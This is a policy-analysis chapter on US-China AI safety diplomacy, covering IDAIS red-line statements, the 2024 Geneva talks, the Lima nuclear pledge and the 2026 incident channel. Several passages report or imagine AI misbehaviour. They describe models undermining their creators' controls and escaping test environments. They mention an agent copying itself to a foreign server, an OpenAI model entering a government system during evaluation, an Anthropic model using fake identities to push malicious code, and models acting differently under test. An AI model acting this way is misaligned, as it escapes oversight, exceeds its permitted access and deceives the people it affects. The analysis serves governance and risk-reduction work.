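The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day, and the organisers say the officials were enthusiastic. The Financial Times, in a story carried by Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' presence as tacit endorsement. Two months later, at the Seoul summit, Zhipu joined Western companies in a voluntary commitment to define unacceptable risks from their models. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the list in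 Beijing, so that meeting may have influenced the company's decision, although the British and South Korean governments were asking companies to join anyway.

At the September 2024 meeting in Venice, the scientists turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. A developer whose model passed a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the model is safe. The statement also proposed international agreements on incident reporting and contingency plans, and funds for research on verification. The signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie and a senior official from Singapore. Futurism criticised the statement as vague about the risks. The scientists gave it to a group of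 policymakers at the meeting, but no government has adopted all of its proposals.

More than 20 experts signed the statement from the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. The list published by IDAIS includes Bowman again, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The signatories said that some AI systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They called for tests before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and systems built to be safe from the start. The group again took its statement to Chinese officials and executives. Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special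 Edition*.

In London in April 2026, Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell signed the latest statement with other researchers, as reported in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statement is mainly about criminals and terrorists. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), predicts that people with few resources will get some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. It asks governments and developers to set thresholds that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delay in release, and to write these thresholds into a legal agreement. Leading AI countries would exchange signs of AI-enabled attacks, and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen what they sell. In May, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to start an official AI dialogue.

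Over the five meetings, the signatories' proposals became more specific and, in one respect, more modest. In the first statement, they wanted governments to be able to shut down any system that crossed a red line. In the latest, they ask governments to test models at home and warn each other about outside attackers. They still discuss loss of control, but mostly as a danger to prepare for. Rival governments can accept the London agenda more easily because it places no limits on their own hackers.

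### Talks on military AI and biology

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who then headed Brookings, convened it. The participants include former officials and military scholars as well as technologists, so the talks can cover subjects that IDAIS mostly avoids. Participants have discussed how much human oversight AI-enabled weapons need and which targets they should never attack.

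The participants have also compiled a shared glossary of AI terms. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security", so two governments could sign the same sentence and understand it differently. An American who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of models that escape human control, while a Chinese official may take the proposal to be about national security.

It is hard to show that the Brookings-Tsinghua talks changed any decision. The 2024 presidential statement on human control of nuclear weapons covered a related subject, but officials negotiated it. It is safer to say that the talks gave both countries a group of people who already understood each other's terms and concerns.

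Talks on biology have produced more concrete proposals. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, issued by a Chinese arms control association and an American non-profit, calls for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, much as the London scientists did. The two groups also say that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Both describe the threat as misuse by non-state actors.

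### Contacts between companies

Few direct contacts on safety between US and Chinese AI companies are known. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. A private mediation firm, the Shaikh Group, arranged the meetings. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, so these were not really talks between competing laboratories.

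IDAIS has brought company staff closer together. Bowman and Tang Jie both signed the Venice statement, and Bowman and StepFun's Zhu Yibo both signed the Shanghai one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and CAICT were also among the contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that covers topics such as how to assess the risk of losing control and how to build secure facilities for testing models. Companies can work through such an agenda in parallel.

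Anthropic's handling of its model Claude Mythos in spring 2026 showed a limit to contact between the US and China. The model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their systems. No Chinese institution was among them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The model could have helped Chinese attackers as easily as Chinese defenders.

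### Who attends, and whether they can speak freely

Chinese scientists can attend these meetings only if their government at least tolerates it, so they are unlikely to reveal an accident at a Chinese laboratory or criticise Beijing's AI policy in front of foreigners. The Soviet participants at Pugwash worked under similar limits, but they were worth persuading, largely because they reported to powerful people at home. A Chinese participant who repeats the official position in the meeting may still take a new argument back to Beijing.

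Some of the Chinese signatories have also given blunt warnings in public, which are hard to dismiss as politeness toward foreign colleagues. Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, a research institute that favours international limits on AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction.

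It is less clear whether such scientists speak for many others in China. AI doomsday warnings feel remote and distinctly Western to many people there, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). The article suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible. An official who trusts those powers will worry less about losing control than Yao does. American visitors who meet only the signatories could easily overestimate how much Beijing shares their fears.

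Most of the signatories also do not decide what the leading companies build. Nobody on the lists from the first four meetings gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba as an employer. Bowman is a researcher at Anthropic, not its chief executive. Zhipu and ByteDance did send senior people in 2024. Academics who trained much of the industry can sometimes get a hearing that a competitor could not, but they cannot delay a model's release. This looks like the easiest of IDAIS's weaknesses to fix, since the organisers could invite the people who run safety testing at more of the leading companies.

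Former US officials argue that talks with China also give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They were discussing official talks, but a careful listener at a scientific meeting could learn something too. Beijing could learn about US work in the same way, so both governments have a reason to tell their scientists to say less.

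### Whether the statements have changed policy

The best evidence that IDAIS has had influence is the careers of its signatories. Three of them, Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng, help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which serves as the country's AI safety institute. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argue that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems, and see the institute as a possible point of contact for foreigners. A scientist who helped write the red lines now has an official reason to discuss them. However, Yao and Xue were prominent long before IDAIS, and Beijing may well have chosen them for that reason.

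Chinese leaders have also begun to use similar language. President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must keep refining "measures to forestall loss of control", and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) repeated much of this. The IDAIS meetings may have kept officials interested in the idea, but they did not introduce it. China's ambassador to the United Nations had said in July 2023, three months before the scientists first met, that humanity must be able to "press the stop button".

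The London statement raises the same difficulty. It warned about non-state attackers in April 2026, and a month later the US treasury secretary cited that threat as the reason for official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander say the turning point was Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April, ten days before the scientists met. The statement and the talks were probably both responses to what the new models could do.

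AI developers have come close to some of the red lines and may have crossed them. The Beijing statement said that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers. Sixteen months later, the Shanghai signatories reported that systems were already undermining their creators' controls. In October 2026, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) described models that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Neither the United States nor China shut down a developer in response to a scientists' statement.

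Signing a statement is easy for scientists, and other groups have issued more of them, including the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) on AI and nuclear weapons, which the British branch of Pugwash has published. The Kazakhstan project had an advantage over these statements because sceptical officials could examine its recordings. AI scientists have no equivalent that both governments accept. A joint test that showed how to detect a model hiding its abilities would probably impress officials more than a sixth consensus statement.

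### What counts as an incident

Technical leaders can be most useful on questions that officials would struggle to answer. Suppose an AI agent in an American laboratory escapes from its test environment, copies itself to a rented server in Singapore and scans a Chinese power company for weaknesses. Nobody loses money, and the laboratory deletes both copies within an hour. A diplomat has no obvious way to decide whether Washington should warn Beijing. Engineers could say whether the agent had help from a person, whether other copies might exist, and whether the scan could have damaged anything. They could use those answers to draft a rule, such as one requiring laboratories to report any agent that reaches a foreign network without authorisation, even if it does no harm.

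Sun Chenghao, who wants both countries to agree on classes of incident in advance, also calls for regular discussions between officials and technical experts, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). His Tsinghua colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other. The October letter proposes an international body to record containment failures, in which a model gets out of the environment meant to hold it. A shared record would give both countries real cases on which to test a definition.

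The two sides could start with small steps. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build environments that can contain them. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported both proposals. Neither would require a government to hold back its own AI development, so both could go ahead even if each side expected the other to keep racing.

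Scientists and company leaders can offer much less when the subject is restraint. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered restrictions on foreign access, and the company withdrew the model. A company that had promised a Chinese partner access would have had to break its promise. Export rules can also limit what researchers tell foreign colleagues. Chinese laboratories depend at least as much on their government's approval.

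Amodei faced a similar limit in September, when he called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI that would need China's cooperation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Amodei can slow Anthropic, but he cannot promise that Washington will restrain other American developers or relax its chip controls in return, as Beijing would want. Chan said at the Brookings event that on China's side, too, any lasting dialogue needs a "green light from the top".

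## The 2024 Geneva talks and the pledge on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping approved the first official US-China talks on AI, in which government experts would discuss the risks of advanced systems, when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment called this a modest result because neither government had explained what form the talks would take. The experts met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting disappointed the Americans. Six months later the presidents still agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, although neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it.

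### Who went to Geneva and what they wanted

On 14 May about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). The table below combines accounts from the White House (*Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, 2024), the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (*China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024), and a Chinese summary on the website Geopolitechs.

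| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security; Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Others present | Officials from the White House, State Department and Commerce Department | Officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
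| Main subjects raised | AI safety and how each government manages risk | AI's economic benefits and a central role for the United Nations in governing it |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | US "restrictions and repression" in AI |

US officials told reporters before the talks that they wanted only an exchange of views, with no joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said American technology protection policies, which include export controls on chips, were "not up for negotiation".

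The delegation had hoped for more. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives a common American version of what went wrong, in which the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

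The attendance list supports only part of this complaint. Beijing did not send only diplomats, since four of the six Chinese bodies present dealt with science, industry, economic planning or the internet. The list does not show how much these officials knew about frontier models, or whether they spoke. The choice of leaders is stronger evidence. Chhabra and Center both worked mainly on emerging technology, as a commentary in Project Syndicate noted, while Yang's job was to manage relations with the United States and other countries in the region. Beijing seems to have treated the meeting as another part of its relationship with the United States, in which chip controls were a major grievance.

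Ryan Hass, a former US official who now heads the China centre at the Brookings Institution, blames the failure on poor preparation. In the podcast episode *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), he calls the talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Diplomats could have discovered this mismatch before the talks, though they might not have been able to resolve it.

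### Why Beijing suspected a trap

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The suspicion was reasonable from their position. Biden's Commerce Department expanded the chip controls four times, as Siddiqui and colleagues recount, and its officials took part in the Geneva talks. China was behind in frontier AI and short of advanced chips, so a freeze on the most capable models would have preserved the American lead.

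Washington replied that the controls were narrow. Sullivan said in November 2024 that they covered only high-end technology with national security uses, a very small fraction of trade between the two countries. But that could hardly reassure Beijing, because developers need high-end chips to build frontier models.

It is harder to judge whether Chinese officials were really unworried about losing control of AI. Sullivan thinks they were unworried. He believes Beijing was focused on applying AI throughout its economy and found the American talk of extreme risks rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts this. He says China trails because it lacks computing power, not because it has chosen a different goal, and that Chinese technologists follow American work closely. If he is right, the officials may have played down the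 risks to avoid discussing limits.

The scientists' meetings give Remler some support. Two months before Geneva, the signatories of the Beijing red lines presented them to senior Chinese officials, so the government had heard the argument, even if it had not accepted it.

Less dramatic subjects might have gone better. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents collected in April 2024. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy, and strong agreement that users should have information about AI systems and their outputs. Domestic policy papers do not show what a delegation is allowed to discuss with a rival. Still, a session on making AI systems more reliable would have given Beijing much less reason to suspect a trap.

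Singer opposes easing US chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, an idea he says was rejected in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks and want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts. Such delegations would help with detailed discussion but would not give Beijing a reason to attend if its main interest was chips. Talks on these terms therefore depend on China being worried about AI itself.

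### Why there was no second round

Sullivan met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Beijing in August 2024, about ten weeks before the US presidential election. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese summary reproduced by the newsletter Pekingnology. Sullivan believed that Xi and Wang sincerely supported the talks but saw them as a long process and felt much less urgency than Washington did.

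After Donald Trump won the election, Sullivan advised the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested", he told the Los Angeles Times. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the new administration's emphasis on innovation and its wish to keep regulation from slowing the industry. Officials who see AI as a race that one country will win outright have little reason to discuss restraint with the other country.

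China and the United States held no formal AI talks for two years after the Geneva meeting. Beijing's willingness to wait and the change of government in Washington both contributed, and either alone might have been enough. RSIS (2024) had warned soon after Geneva that AI talks could not be fully separated from the wider relationship. Meanwhile, accidents involving frontier systems were becoming more common, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in September 2026.

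### The sentence agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, and agreed on the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published those English words in its own summary of the meeting, the White House in *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Neither summary defined the terms or provided for inspection. The sentence comes in a passage about AI but does not mention AI itself. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the meaning plainer by adding "instead of AI".

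Before the 2023 Woodside summit, experts had already told reporters that the United States and China might agree to keep AI out of nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) noted that by May 2024 the United States had publicly promised to keep humans in control of its own nuclear weapons, while China had said nothing on the matter. Beijing reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

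The Geneva talks may have helped a little in reaching the pledge on nuclear weapons. The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides at the talks stressed their wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. However, VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* suggests that the talks did not cover nuclear decisions. Both reports could be right if the officials expressed the general wish but did not negotiate over it.

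Beijing has not explained why it agreed in November. At a briefing in Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently declined to sign a text in Seoul opposing the use of AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether China's position had changed. Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

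Xi probably accepted the pledge because it applied equally to both countries and did nothing to stop China from catching up in AI. He could agree to it and still complain about American technology restrictions, as he did at the same meeting. A limit on frontier models would have directly raised the dispute over chips.

### What "human control" leaves open

The presidents did not define "human control" or "the decision to use", so a government could follow the wording of the pledge and still rely heavily on AI in the minutes before a launch.

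Early warning is the most worrying case. Suppose an AI system watches satellite and radar data for incoming missiles, never misses a real attack, and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a million days the system would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be only about 1 per cent. A president who had ten minutes to respond, and had heard only that the system was right 99.99 per cent of the time, could easily believe that an attack was almost certain. A human would still make the decision, but would have badly misunderstood the machine's estimate.

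Software that advises commanders raises a similar problem. It could rank the possible responses to an attack, or leave out the option of waiting. It could also recommend raising missiles' readiness, which the other side might notice and take for preparation to strike. None of these is clearly a "decision to use" nuclear weapons.

The sentence also does not specify which human must decide, so a junior officer who approves whatever appears on the screen could satisfy it as well as a president could. A stricter pledge could have required that a named authority give the order and that people confirm any warning using evidence that had not passed through the same AI system.

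The two governments would have needed officials to work through such questions after the summit, but they lacked the bureaucratic structures to develop and carry out AI agreements. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still reported this gap in 2026.

### What a pledge can do without checks

Each side already had strong reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. A leader who let software launch them would give up an enormous power and risk national destruction through a programming error, whatever the rival did. Keeping humans in control was therefore worthwhile even if only one side did it, so each president could agree to it without trusting the other.

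But those reasons could weaken. A government that fears a surprise strike on its leaders may want a system that can retaliate after they are dead. The temptation is probably greater for the side with fewer weapons, since a first strike could destroy a larger share of them. RSIS cites estimates from early 2024 of about 500 Chinese warheads and 3,708 American ones. Faster missiles would add to the temptation by leaving leaders less time to decide.

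The pledge would be most useful to cautious officials in that situation. A Chinese officer who opposed an automatic launch system could quote Xi's own words, which would be much safer than disagreeing with a superior on personal judgement. An American official could cite the statement too, but it would probably have less influence in Washington. Biden left office two months after Lima, and Sullivan admitted that Trump's team had given no assurance that it would carry out the agreement. Xi remained in power, so the pledge may have had more influence inside the Chinese system, where outsiders are least able to observe it.

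The pledge also gives others a standard to cite. If a leak revealed that one country was building an automatic launch system, its rival, allies and other nuclear states could point to the sentence that country's president had endorsed. This would embarrass the offender, though embarrassment might not matter much to a government that believed its survival was at stake.

The pledge is very weak evidence of compliance. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China plans to automate launch decisions. The analyst also thinks China would endorse the pledge 90 per cent of the time if it had such plans, to hide them, and 95 per cent of the time if it did not. The endorsement should then lower the analyst's estimate only to about 9.5 per cent. Satellite images would not help much either, because a command post where an officer weighs each warning looks the same from above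 as one where the officer approves everything. The presidents' agreement in Lima therefore does not make it safe for either military to drop any of its own precautions.

### Whether the pledge is empty

A critic could say that the two presidents gave up nothing. Before the Woodside summit, Joe Wang, a former State Department and White House official, predicted that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. If neither country intended to hand over control, and neither can detect whether the other has, the pledge seems to prohibit nothing important.

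The best reply is that governments should make such promises while they have little to give up by making them. Once a military has spent years on an automatic system and come to depend on it, the people who built it will resist any rule against it. If the promise came first, they have to explain why the president's words no longer apply. Sullivan also described the sentence as a foundation for later work, and told the Los Angeles Times that it had been "a breaking of the seal". In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model probably contributed more to that agreement than the sentence from Lima did.

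China's months of reluctance are weaker evidence than they seem that the pledge meant something to Beijing. It may have held out because it disliked nuclear talks with a country that had far more warheads, or because it preferred to save the concession for a summit.

Most of the evidence that would settle the dispute is secret. The pledge mattered if planners in either country dropped or changed a project because of it, or kept a human step even though their own tests had shown it was slower. New rules would count only if officials adopted them because of the pledge. The US prohibition does not count, because the Biden administration issued it in October 2024, a month before the Lima meeting. The pledge was empty if either military automated more of the steps leading to a launch and nobody involved thought the pledge worth mentioning. Judging by the public record, it probably changed very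 little in 2024, when neither side was under pressure to break it. Outsiders could learn more if the two governments tried to agree on which warning and advisory systems it covers, because a definition would limit their freedom more than the pledge itself, which barely limits it.

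## The US-China AI Dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in September 2026, more than two years after their meeting in Geneva. Within a week they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December, neither government had said publicly who would run the channel or how serious an incident must be before one side warns the other.

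### From Beijing to New York

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by a US president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that he and President Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but they did not formalise it.

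US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC during the visit that he wanted a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), a blog post that reproduces his remarks. He said Washington would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Beijing was unlikely to welcome that plan because it wants the United Nations to lead on AI rules.

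The two governments took four months to hold a meeting. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that talks would take place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries.

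In September, each side suspected that warnings about AI were a trick to help the other. When leaders of American companies called for tighter limits on frontier development, Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" that would give China an advantage. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Chinese state media called the same warnings fearmongering that would give the United States an advantage. US agencies had also just accused six Chinese companies of copying American models.

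The talks took place on 20 September at the New York headquarters of JPMorgan, which lent the space. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented the proposal as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

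Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described them as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Stanciuc noted that Beijing listed AI among the subjects but did not respond publicly to the proposal for alerts.

In New York, the officials who negotiate tariffs also led the talks on AI, whereas the Americans who went to Geneva in 2024 worked mainly on technology. This probably made the New York talks easier to arrange, since the officials were already meeting about trade and both sides wanted a deal. It also exposed the AI talks to trade disputes. A truce on tariffs and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls were both due to expire on 10 November, and a breakdown over either could have ended the AI talks too.

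### What the governments announced in Washington

After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own summary of what the presidents had agreed. The table compares the passages on AI in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

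| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
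| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The passages are so similar that officials must have worked on them together. Both refer to a "next" exchange, so the two governments apparently counted the New York talks as the first. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese.

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, but Beijing wrote "AI" throughout. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so in an emergency, a Chinese duty officer who read about an "SI incident" might imagine something much worse than an ordinary AI agent breaking into a website.

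The leaders also emphasised different dangers. Xi said the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said much the same, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). An incident channel would have to handle both a criminal who directs a model to attack a bank and a model that attacks the bank without instructions, but only the first is clearly misuse.

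American officials were careful to limit what they had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The presidents had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also found no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

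### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

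In the same speech, Bessent said the relationship between Trump and Xi now defined relations between their countries (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). The presidents' frequent meetings gave officials a reason to finish the September texts. But the Geneva talks did not continue after a change of president, and a dialogue that depends on Trump and Xi getting along could end just as suddenly.

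Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report on the Chinese government's website. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The Xinhua report did not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

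Back in Washington the next day, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. He first said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also mentions "other safeguards", but neither government has said what these are.

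Bessent's two versions differ a good deal. "Any military decision" would include a drone choosing one target, while a "major operation" might include only the order to start a campaign. The word "involved" is as vague as "human control" was in the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but both governments published that pledge in the same words. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting contains the general phrase about human control but no reference to military decisions, so for now the public has only an American description of the understanding.

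It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date. By 5 December neither had announced that AI delegations had met. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the summit as the exchange, though a short conversation between presidents would have left little time to compare methods for testing models. Officials may also have met privately.

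Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), an interview recorded on 23 November, treats that summit as the next step for US-China relations as a whole. By early December, neither government had announced when the incident channel would open.

### What is public about the channel

Both governments have confirmed that they intend to set up the channel. Bessent has added that it will be direct and that either side should be able to give swift warning of a serious incident involving its own models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and EconoTimes point out how much is still missing:

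- the office in each capital that will send and receive messages
- the kind of incident, or the amount of damage, that calls for a warning
- what a warning has to contain
- what the receiver must do after getting one

The governments have also not said whether warnings are mandatory or what role AI companies will play. They may have settled some of this in private, and there are good reasons to keep the technical details of a secure line secret. But companies have to know the threshold to report incidents in time.

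Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the lack of criteria is itself dangerous. According to EconoTimes, he said that one country could mistake a technical event for an attack if the two sides don't share an idea of what deserves a warning and how to respond.

### How a warning would travel

The two governments first need to settle which incidents call for a message. If the threshold is too low, reports of ordinary hacking will overwhelm staff, and if it is too high, real dangers will go unreported. It would be better to base the rule on an incident's effects, such as unauthorised access to a foreign network, than on its cause, because in the first hours nobody may know whether a person directed the AI agent involved.

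Two incidents from 2026 show how hard the line is to draw. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Neither incident appears to have harmed China, but Chinese officials might want to know about both because a similar model could do the same to a Chinese ministry or software project.

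Separating urgent alerts from routine notices would help. A government would send an urgent alert if an incident might harm the other country or look like an attack on it. It would send a routine notice, perhaps within a week, about other incidents the rival could learn from. Routine notices would also give the channel the regular traffic that the older US-China lines lack.

Bessent's phrase about a country's own models leaves another gap. Suppose a gang in a third country downloads an open-weight Chinese model and uses it to attack American hospitals. Beijing may not know about the attack, and Washington may not know which model the gang used. The simplest rule would be that the first government to learn of a serious incident tells the other, regardless of who built the model.

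Washington and Beijing each need an office that is staffed at all hours and allowed to send a first alert without asking a minister. The US Treasury negotiated the channel, but it is not an obvious place to watch for runaway AI agents. The American centre that already exchanges missile notices with Moscow has more suitable routines, though its staff would need technical help. In Beijing, the harder problem is that alerts need approval from the top. The leadership could partly solve this by approving a standard form in advance, so that a duty officer would only have to fill it in.

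The first alert should separate what the sender knows from what it is guessing. It should state what happened and when, whether the system is still active, what the sender is doing about it and how the receiver can protect itself. Officials will be tempted to add reassurances they cannot yet support. If they say the danger is over and a second copy of the agent turns up an hour later, the receiver will have less reason to believe the next message.

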